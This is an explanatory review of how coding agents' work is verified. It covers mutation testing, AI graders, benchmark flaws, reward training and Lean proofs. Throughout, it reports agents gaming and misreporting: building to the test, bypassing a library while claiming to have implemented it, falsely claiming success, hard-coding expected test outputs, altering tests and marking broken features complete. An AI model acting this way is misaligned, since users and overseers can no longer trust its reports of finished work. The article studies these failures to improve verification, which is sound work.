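The technique is close to mutation testing, which usually changes a single instruction. *Extreme* mutation testing empties a whole method, which produces far fewer versions to test but shows the tests' weaknesses in less detail, according to *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021). In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018), Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues used extreme mutation testing to look for methods that the tests run but whose contents can be deleted without any test failing. They found some in all 21 Java projects they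 examined, making up between 1% and 46% of the methods analysed.

One of these methods, in the library Commons IO, writes the same data to two outputs. Its test checked only that the two outputs matched, so it still passed when the method was emptied and both outputs stayed empty. The project accepted a stricter test, but when developers from three projects looked at 101 such methods, they thought only 30 were worth the extra work.

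In the Java projects, the tests ran the method but did not check what it did. The unused methods in the Angular libraries never ran, so a coverage report for the library's files would have exposed them too. Ablation would also catch a demo that calls the library but ignores the result.

Some developers already use a simple form of ablation. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes the developer Simon Willison's rule for new tests: "That test should fail if you revert the implementation." Reverting everything the agent wrote would not have exposed the unused libraries, because it removes the demo along with the library, and the tests then fail as the rule requires. To find out whether the score depends on the library, someone has to disable the library and leave the demo in place.

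### Whether the agents gamed the tests

At the end of the GPT run with no library, the agent reported that it had implemented "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" and that 222 tests had passed. It had put everything in one 1,758-line application file, and when the researchers ran the tests themselves, 221 passed. A user who took those passes as proof of a finished library would have been mistaken, but it is harder to say whether the agent made the same mistake or gamed the tests.

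Ma and colleagues see evidence of both deliberate gaming and honest mistakes. In another run, GPT wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds like gaming. But the final reports describe libraries that the code does not contain, and the researchers take this as a sign that the agents did not see what was missing. A false report would fit deliberate gaming just as well. An agent's comments during a run are not a reliable guide either, since Claude spoke of finding "the minimum implementation needed" to satisfy the tests in a run where its library handled all four features.

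The researchers call the behaviour "building to the test" and distinguish it from reward hacking, which most accounts describe as exploiting a faulty measure. They argue that their tests were sound, since a correct library would pass all of them and the agents could not read the test code. The instructions also did not make passing the tests the goal, though this point is weaker for the runs without the warning, where passing was one of two conditions for stopping.

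The tests could not detect whether the demo used the library. Krentsel and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which requires no intent, would probably cover the result. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) also use the term broadly. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for individual features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features and counted any shortfall on the hidden tests as reward hacking.

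Their examples show how much this definition covers. In one, an agent asked to write a C compiler instead stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. In another, a database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for each kind of query could not share information with the rest. Zhao and colleagues do not consider the database failure deliberate, and found such failures much more common than tricks like storing the outputs.

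Ma and colleagues never state in their instructions, which they publish in full, that the demo must use the library. They regard using the library as standard practice that a competent developer would follow unprompted. They could still have easily written the requirement down, and a simple script could check whether the demo calls the library. They did not test whether either step would have helped, but they suggest trying a structural check of this kind.

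### What one task and 18 runs can establish

GPT bypassed its library in five of six runs and Claude in two of six, but with so few runs the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24 by Fisher's exact test). The effect of the warning is equally uncertain. The two agents together bypassed the library in two of six runs with the warning and five of six without it, but the instructions also changed in other ways when the warning was removed.

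All 18 runs involved the same component, and both models now have successors. Ma and colleagues claim to have shown that the failure occurs, but not how common it is. They have released the agents' code and the audit program, so others can check the verdicts. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with other agents or another library.

The nearest evidence from other tasks is in *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models, including GPT-5.5, on adding features to existing AI agents. In 28 of the 33 runs that delivered anything, some of the new features were missing, never called or only partly implemented. When the same models built agents from scratch, they claimed in 6 of their 42 final reports to have completed work, but their own records contradicted those claims.

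Ma and colleagues also conclude that no agent in their 18 runs checked the library, unprompted, the way a user would experience it. This may be too strong, because in one run without the tests, Claude reported that it had built a demo app that exercised sorting and selection. How often agents run such demos also seems to vary between models. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its program's demo at least once in every trial, GPT-5 in 53% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20%. But running the demo would not have exposed an unused library in Ma and colleagues' experiment, because the demos worked.

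## AI graders that decide whether an agent finished its task

Agents also book flights, issue refunds and answer customers, and developers don't write a test suite for each request. Instead, they often have a second language model, an AI grader, decide whether the agent finished. The grader receives the task and a record of the agent's messages and actions. Some graders also receive a rubric (a list of criteria with points for each). The grader returns a verdict, sometimes with a confidence score.

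### Reading the record or checking the result

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the environment afterwards. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's list of special requests is still empty. A grader that reads only the final message might accept this. ThinkingBox inspects the records instead, roughly like this:

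```python
assert quiet_room_request in booking["special_requests"]
assert ticket["status"] == "solved"
```

This check accepts any sequence of actions that leaves the right records. It cannot determine whether the agent warned the guest that the hotel does not guarantee a quiet room, because a warning can be worded in many ways. ThinkingBox uses an AI grader to answer that one yes-or-no question.

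To check the outcome automatically, someone has to work out in advance which records should change. That is practical for a benchmark, but a company monitoring thousands of real conversations doesn't have a list of the correct changes for each one, so a grader that needs only the transcript is attractive.

### How often failed agents claimed success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' claims with outcomes on two benchmarks. In tau2-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. In AppWorld, they carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping.

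Of 9,876 tau2-bench runs, 1,730 failed. A program searched the last message of each failed run for claims such as "successfully" and admissions such as "I cannot". It labelled the run a false success if the message contained a claim and no admission. A person checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them.

AppWorld needs no such search, because the agents record either "success" or "fail" in a database. Two of the four agent designs reported success every time they finished. Advani excluded both, along with all runs that ended without a report.

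| Setting | Failed runs counted | Share that claimed success |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| tau2-bench, shop | 895 | 47–48% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% |

These are shares of failed runs. The 616 false successes in tau2-bench made up only 6% of all its runs. The AppWorld share depends heavily on leaving out the two designs' 1,042 runs without a report. If all of those runs failed, the share of failures with a false claim drops to 49%.

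How often a claimed success is real matters more to someone reading an agent's report. In the two AppWorld designs, agents reported success in 2,014 runs, but 1,425 of those runs (71%) had failed. Among runs with a report, agents claimed success after nearly every completed task and after 75.8% of failed ones, so a claim of success was only about 1.3 times as likely after a completed task as after a failed one. The models were old and included GPT-4o, so the 71% figure is weak evidence about current agents.

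False successes varied widely among the newer models in tau2-bench, making up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks that it had. The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer in that domain can independently verify the state of the system. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because there is only one such domain, with 15 false successes.

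### Why AI graders missed the false claims

Advani then gave about 300 of the tau2-bench runs to five AI graders, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several different prompts. Advani turned each grader's verdict and confidence into a score for how likely the run was to have failed, and evaluated the scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

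The best combination of grader and prompt, Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's final message removed, scored 0.64. Sonnet scored 0.63 when given the benchmark's own list of expected actions.

Advani attributes the failure to surface cues, mainly confident closing messages. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the graders gave runs with confident claims failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs where the agent admitted failure. Some gap is reasonable, because an admission is good evidence that a run failed. The wording also can't fully explain the failure, since removing the final message helped Sonnet but made DeepSeek-R1 slightly worse. When Advani removed everything the agent had written to the customer, the best AUROC was 0.61. The graders apparently also struggled to tell from the tool calls and their results whether the right records had changed.

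On AppWorld, the graders saw only the sequence of calls to the apps, sometimes along with the task, and the best AUROC was 0.54. Advani concludes that the graders mistook long sequences for completed work. However, the agent had failed in every run in this comparison, and it falsely claimed success in some and reported honestly in others. The graders had to say whether the agent completed its task, and the right answer was always no, so the 0.54 does not measure how well they tell success from failure.

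### Text classifiers that did better

A much simpler method did better on tau2-bench. Advani trained classifiers that count words and pairs of words and learn which ones are typical of false successes. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks that were not in the training data.

The classifiers do not check the database either. They had an advantage because they had learned from labelled runs in the same settings, while the graders had no examples. Hiding the 30 most informative terms lowered the classifiers' AUROC by only 0.001, which suggests that they did not rely mainly on recognising the phrases that defined the labels.

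The classifiers learned patterns that were partly specific to each business. Those trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the reverse, averaged 0.67 to 0.70, not far above Sonnet's 0.64. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business, the simpler of the two classifiers recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83.

Advani also reports that people who review the 10% of runs with the highest scores find 72% of false successes when the classifier does the scoring and 13% when the best grader does. This comparison is unfair to the grader because false successes were more common in the runs it ranked. The published figures imply a rate of about 45% in those runs and about 7% in the classifier's. Even a perfect ranking of the grader's runs would put only 22% of the false successes in the top tenth. The AUROC comparison does not have this problem, because AUROC does not depend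 on how common false successes are.

### Graders that examine screenshots

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for the Universal Verifier, an AI grader at Microsoft for agents that operate websites. The grader first writes a rubric from the task alone, because a model that has already seen the run tends to invent criteria that suit that run. It then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the run from them, trusting them over the agent's claims. A separate step looks for side effects that the user didn't request, such as an extra item in a shopping basket.

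The verifier scores the agent's work separately from the outcome. An agent that finds the right product but cannot get past a login page fails on the outcome, though it can earn full marks for its work.

The table compares the verifier's outcome verdicts with human labels on 106 runs, alongside two earlier graders. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the published error rates.

| Grader | Model | Correct runs passed | Wrong runs passed | Likelihood ratio |
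|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 88% | 60% | 1.5 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 82% | 28% | 2.9 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 88% | 40% | 2.2 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 71% | 26% | 2.7 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 69% | 8% | 8.6 |

A pass from the Universal Verifier is good evidence that an agent finished its task, but the verifier passes only about 69% of correct runs. That figure is rough because the error rates imply that only about 18 of the 106 runs were correct. On another 140 runs, the verifier passed just 1% of the wrong ones, though its developers had used those runs to build it.

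A grader's design and its underlying model both seem to matter. Rosset and colleagues credit the design rather than the model, but switching the WebVoyager grader from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 more than halved its false passes.

The result is compatible with Advani's. Screenshots can show whether an item is in the basket, whatever the agent says. Rosset's failed runs also included all kinds of failure, while Advani tested only failures where the agent claimed success, which are probably harder to detect.

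Human labels are an imperfect standard too. When the annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. They may have noticed failures they had missed, or they may have been swayed by the reasoning in some cases.

Side effects are still hard to detect without screenshots. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested graders on 292 runs by web agents, using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of real cases found. The graders scored 84% to 90% at noticing when an agent repeated itself, but language models scored only 27% to 34% on side effects. A grader can see repetition in the list of actions, but it has to know what the user did not want in order to recognise a side effect.

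### When a program passes an agent that did nothing

A check of the final state can also be wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for agent benchmarks and applies it to ten of them. In seven, including SWE-bench, a pass did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task.

In tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, 38% of the airline tasks were deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change. A good agent refuses and changes nothing, so the benchmark passed any run on these tasks that left the database unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore scored 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Another useless agent, which copied the whole database into its answer, scored 40%, because a few more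 tasks only required the answer to contain certain text.

A check that only confirms the database is unchanged will pass both an agent that rightly refused a request and an agent that did nothing. To tell them apart, the check also has to examine what the agent looked up or told the customer. Running an agent that does nothing is an easy way to find this fault in a benchmark, much as running a test on the buggy code shows whether the test can detect the bug.

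Zhu and colleagues recommend that checks of the final state accept every state a successful agent could produce, cover records that should stay the same, and use a target state that is hard to reach by accident. Programmatic checks can also reject correct work. In OSWorld, which tests how agents use a computer, 13 of 46 browser tasks had broken because the websites had changed.

Some of these faults have since been fixed. The team's code repository, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, has a patch that stops the do-nothing agent from scoring 38%, and another for OSWorld. *SABER* (2025) corrected contradictory airline policies and ambiguous instructions in tau-bench, such as a request to pay with "the credit card" when the customer has several. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns of faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks and directs users to a version without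 them. Sierra, the benchmark's developer, announced corrections to the airline, shop and telecom tasks in *𝜏³-Bench*. The documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation tool, lists more than 75 task fixes in that release.

Advani's runs came from tau2-bench, so some of the false successes may have been real successes that the benchmark marked as failures. Anthropic describes one such case, in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution.

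### What a false pass does in training

Developers also use graders and tests to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes attempts like those that earned above-average rewards more likely. If the model earns a reward for passing, it is also rewarded for wrong work that passes by mistake.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts to book a hotel room. It books the room in 30 and falsely claims to have booked it in the other 70. The grader passes 90% of the real bookings (27) and 40% of the false claims (28), so more than half of the rewards go to false claims. Training can still improve the agent, because the average reward is 0.9 for a real booking and only 0.4 for a false claim. If the grader passed 95% of false claims, false claims would have the higher average reward, and training would make them more common.

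*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives this result for GRPO, a widely used training method. The direction of learning depends on the sign of

*J* = P(pass if correct) − P(pass if wrong).

The share of correct attempts rises if *J* is positive, falls if it is negative, and doesn't change systematically if it is zero. *J* is positive exactly when the likelihood ratio is above 1, so in this model even a weak grader with a ratio above 1 eventually trains the agent to do the task.

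This conclusion assumes that the grader passes all wrong attempts at the same rate. Suppose instead that it passes every wrong attempt that ends with a confident message and rejects all other wrong attempts.

| Attempt | Number | Passes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the room | 30 | 27 | 0.9 |
| Confident false claim | 28 | 28 | 1.0 |
| Other false claim | 42 | 0 | 0 |

The grader still passes 40% of the wrong attempts, and *J* is still 0.5 at the start. But a confident false claim now gets more reward than a real booking. Training would first reduce the other false claims, which would look like progress, and then increasingly favour the confident ones over real bookings.

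Consistent false passes do not always do measurable harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small Qwen model on 250 short programming tasks, once with about three tests per task as the reward and once with about a hundred different ones. The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded false passes found that about 48% of the weighted total was truly wrong code. Yet on new tasks, the model trained with the stronger tests did only 0.2 points better, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely.

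The false passes did not become more common during training, and the untrained model had already made the same mistakes. Zhang therefore thinks the model was being rewarded for errors it already made, not learning to exploit the tests. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which consistent false passes, unlike random ones, made training stall or collapse.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that a training reward needs three properties that are hard to combine. It must be scalable (practical to produce in large numbers), faithful to what the user wants, and robust, meaning that it stays accurate when a model is training to score well on it. In the team's view, tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what users want. AI graders are scalable and faithful, but a model can learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust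 but cannot grade enough attempts.

Advani's results suggest that an AI grader that sees only a transcript is not very faithful either. Tests can also be less robust than this scheme implies. On three versions of SWE-bench, the Qwen Team found that 28.57% of results were passes obtained through shortcuts, such as retrieving the original fix or changing the tests. After the team filtered out badly specified training tasks and monitored the agent's actions, that share fell to 0.56%, while legitimate passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

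*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers must keep improving their graders. Zhang saw no growth in false passes over 400 training steps on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but that is a weak test of a claim about much more capable agents.

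## Computer-checked proofs and the statements they prove

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules, which makes it far stricter than a test suite or an AI grader. An accepted proof establishes its statement, but people can still misread the result, because the statement is in a formal language and may differ from the one they have in mind.

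Lean is a programming language and proof checker in which people write definitions and proofs. A Lean theorem has a statement and a proof. The statement might be that for any real numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, if *a* > *b* and *b* > *c*, then *a* > *c*. The proof is code that a small program called the kernel checks. If the kernel accepts it, the statement follows from the definitions it uses and a few axioms, assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Nobody has to trust the author's reasoning, whether the author is a mathematician or an AI model.

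### Missing steps, extra axioms and faulty kernels

Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing step and carry on. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that if an intermediate result contains a single `sorry`, Lean still accepts everything built on that result. Authors can also declare their own axioms, so a dishonest author could declare the theorem itself as an axiom.

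The command `#print axioms` exposes both problems by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through earlier results. A missing step appears in the list as `sorryAx`. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so any other axiom needs an explanation.

The kernel can have bugs too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a past soundness bug, the kind that can let a checker accept an invalid proof. One safeguard is to check the proof with a second kernel. Lean's chief architect, de Moura, explains in *Lean* (2026) that this is possible because Lean can export its proofs for independent checking.

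Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a test in which six kernels accepted all 26 Lean files behind one website. But 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond the theorems in those files. More kernels would not have caught these statements, because a kernel checks only the Lean code, not the page that describes it.

Some proofs are too large for most readers to check themselves. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The Xena post's author ran out of memory when he tried to compile it, and succeeded after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

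### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that the result must be in order. This Lean code defines a program that always returns an empty list, and proves that it meets the specification:

```lean
def mySort (input : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_sorted (input : List Nat) :
    (mySort input).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
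```

The theorem states that no number in the result is larger than any number after it. An empty list has no numbers in the wrong order, so the proof needs only one fact from Lean's library. The proof is valid even though the program is useless.

The specification should also require the result to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times:

```lean
theorem mySort_correct (input : List Nat) :
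    (mySort input).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (mySort input).Perm input
```

Nobody can prove this for `mySort`, because an empty list is not a rearrangement of 3, 1, 3.

One way to find such a gap is to check whether obviously wrong programs satisfy the specification. This is mutation testing with a specification in place of the tests. The table shows this check for four possible specifications on the input 3, 1, 3.

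| Output | Sorted | Sorted, same length | Sorted, same set of values | Sorted rearrangement of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| 0, 0, 0 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 1, 3 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| 1, 1, 3 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| 1, 3, 3 (correct) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

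Only the last specification rejects all four wrong outputs. For a list of numbers, it allows exactly one result, though it doesn't limit how long the program takes. If the items were customer records sorted by age, it would also allow customers of the same age to appear in any order.

### Assumptions that nothing satisfies

A theorem of the form "if A, then B" is false only if there is a case where A holds and B does not. If A can never hold, there is no such case, so the theorem is true whatever B is.

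Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, give an example from Kimina, an AI model that translates mathematics into Lean. They gave it a deliberately wrong claim, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) Kimina's translation made *x* a natural number. But 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, so no natural number gives 5, and the wrong claim became provable. Stripped down, the first line below is the translated claim and the second is a way to detect the problem:

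```lean
theorem claim (x : ℕ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) : 3 ^ (x + 2) = 51  -- provable
theorem alarm (x : ℕ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) : False             -- also provable
```

`False` is a statement that never holds, so proving it from a set of assumptions shows that the assumptions contradict each other. A single example that satisfies all the assumptions shows that they don't. When Cornish and colleagues gave Kimina the correct claim, Kimina made *x* a real number, and an *x* of about 1.46 satisfies the assumption.

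Engineers who verify computer chips met this problem long before AI models wrote specifications. Suppose a specification requires that every request to a circuit eventually gets an acknowledgement. A design in which no request can occur meets it, even if the part that sends acknowledgements is broken. Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (1997), in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas*, call such a pass vacuous and describe how to detect it automatically. In this example, their method amounts to replacing "gets an acknowledgement" with something impossible and checking again. If the design still passes, the acknowledgement did not affect the result. In their experience, about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design, and this always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the assumptions about its surroundings.

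### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems, all written by an unreleased AI model. About 45% came with Lean code. A day later the company withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

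Xena notes that none of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel rejects a step that fails because of a wrong sign, so an attempt to prove these results in Lean would very probably have exposed the error. However, the withdrawals are weak evidence of Lean's value, because they all stem from one mistake and more than half of the manuscripts in the release had no Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning, in the files that came with the release, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

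A manuscript that comes with Lean code may still have no checked proof of its main theorem. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Xena found about 38 (13%) where the code does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow.

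Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By mid-November nobody had checked this systematically, according to a Xena post, although its author had no reason to expect the checks to fail.

A paper can also claim more than its Lean code proves, even when the code proves the main result. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which in effect rules out spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. A single such space is enough to disprove it, and Lean accepted a proof that one exists. The accompanying papers also state that there are infinitely many, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out, but the theorem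 about one sphere does not establish that.

The argument in the code may also differ from the argument in the paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can blow up. The mismatch does not undermine the theorem, because a checked proof of the right statement is enough to establish it. But the written proof could contain errors, so a mathematician who wants to reuse its argument has to check it separately.

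Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Since their result is about translating all possible texts, it doesn't prevent an expert from deciding whether a particular Lean statement is right.

### Reading the definitions

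To do that, the expert has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a statement weaker is more dangerous, because the proof still succeeds.

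Some statements are hard to check by reading because they depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement needs about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, including those of all the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases outside the regular families. The Xena post says that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and that he considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

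The proof is evidence against some errors in the definitions. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If the code defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would usually be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. The proof is not evidence against a definition that is too broad, because if one entry on the list accidentally included many other groups, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove.

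### How faithfully AI models translate statements

AI models increasingly write the formal statements as well as the proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. If every faithful translation compiled, then so did about 73% of the unfaithful ones, and a successful compile would raise the probability that a translation was faithful only from 60.5% to about 68%.

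Unfaithful translations do the most harm when the original is wrong, because checking is meant to find the error. To test this, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematics problems and had a language model change each one slightly to make it wrong. They gave both versions to eight AI models to translate into Lean, and a separate AI system tried to prove or refute each translation. If it proved the translation of a wrong step, the translator had changed the step's meaning, which the team calls silent correction.

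All four models trained specially for translation often silently corrected steps. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three hardest of the four problem sets. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training these models to produce provable Lean code teaches them to repair errors. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected far fewer steps.

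The method can only establish a minimum rate of unfaithful translation. A model that translated every correct step as 0 = 0 and every wrong one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score, even though its translations were unrelated to the original steps.

Students' proofs show the same pattern. Experts judged that *LeanSide* (2026), a system that helps students with proofs, had unfaithfully translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%) into Lean. In one typical mistranslation, the student had forgotten to transpose a matrix, which left two matrices that could not be multiplied. The statement would not compile in Lean, so the system kept revising it until it did, which corrected the student's mistake.

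Specifications for programs have similar faults. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of AI-written specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Some of the specifications accepted wrong outputs and others rejected correct ones. AI models asked to judge the specifications missed a quarter of these failures.

### Proofs about software

A proof about software may be about a formal description of the program, not the program itself. If an AI model reads the code and writes the description, it can leave out an error path, and the proof will still succeed. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, report that when Claude was asked to describe how the servers of etcd, a widely used key-value store, stay in agreement, it essentially reproduced the description in the research paper that introduced the method. The result passed every check but had little to do with etcd's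 code. In the benchmark this example comes from, descriptions by leading models scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code.

A description that can run as a program is easier to test, because developers can run it and the real program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this as a low-effort way to catch some translation errors, though it doesn't prove that the description and the program always agree.

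Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project that avoids this problem by proving theorems about compiled code. Claude worked on 123 open-source libraries that already had fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the test program crash. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

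This is a very strong result, but "Claude proved these libraries secure" would overstate it. A more accurate version for one library would be: "Compiled for RISC-V chips and run in a single thread, this test program cannot cause a memory error on any input of up to 64 megabytes." Each condition matters to somebody who uses the library:

- Most laptops and phones use other kinds of chip, for which the compiled code is different.
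- An application may call parts of the library that the test program never calls.
- Claude fixed bugs in some libraries before proving anything about them, so those proofs do not cover older copies.
- An image library that always returned a blank picture could satisfy the theorem, just as the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification.

A proof can rule out wrong results only if there is a specification of what the program should produce. The same project included one such proof, which showed that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard.

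Verified code also has to work with code that nobody has verified. Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems whose developers had proved that groups of networked computers would behave correctly. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. A toolkit that the team built to test these three parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

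## What one coding team asks agents to show before they report success

Few programs have a formal specification, so most teams still depend on tests and on what their agents report about them. Anthropic has published several accounts of how it deals with this, mainly in Claude Code, which now writes about 90% of its own code. Most of what follows is Anthropic's account of its own product and practice, not a controlled test, so it is good evidence of what the company recommends but much weaker evidence that the recommendations work.

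### Features that agents marked as complete too early

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes agents that had to build a copy of the claude.ai chat website over many sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. Late in the project, an agent would sometimes see how much already existed and declare the job done. The engineers therefore had the first agent list more than 200 features, such as opening a new chat and getting an answer, and mark them all as failing. Later agents worked on one feature at a time and had instructions to change only the marks in the list.

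The agents still marked broken features as complete. They had often run unit tests or sent requests to the development server with the command-line tool `curl`, but had not noticed that the feature failed for someone using the website. A server can answer such a request correctly even if the button that should send it does nothing.

The agents did much better when they had a tool for operating a browser and an explicit instruction to test as a human user would. Anthropic calls the improvement dramatic but gives no figures. The tool and the instruction were introduced together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The tool could not show the agents the browser's built-in alert windows, and features that used these windows tended to have more bugs.

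That account is a year old and is about models such as Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that assumptions about what a model cannot do become outdated as models improve, so current models may need less prompting to open a browser.

### Three kinds of test and what they miss

In November 2026, Osmani, in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommended three kinds of test for agents. If a team can invest in only one, Osmani would choose end-to-end tests, which operate the whole program the way a user does. For a shop, one might look like this:

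```python
page.goto("https://shop.example")
page.get_by_text("Add to cart").click()
page.get_by_text("Checkout").click()
page.get_by_text("Place order").click()
expect(page.get_by_text("Thank you")).to_be_visible()
```

When an end-to-end test fails, the agent can see which step went wrong and look at a screenshot, whereas a unit test might report only a timeout. But this shop test looks only for a thank-you message, so it would pass even if the shop charged the wrong amount or never saved the order. Osmani's claim that end-to-end tests are hard to fool because "either the whole feature works or it doesn't" is therefore too strong. The 222 browser tests for the table component were also end-to-end tests, and agents passed them with libraries that the demo did not use.

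Osmani acknowledges in *Agentic Verification* (2026) that end-to-end tests are slower than unit tests and more often flaky, meaning they sometimes fail when nothing is wrong. Agents learn from flaky tests to rerun a failing test instead of fixing the code. Osmani advises keeping a small set of end-to-end tests for the most important things users do.
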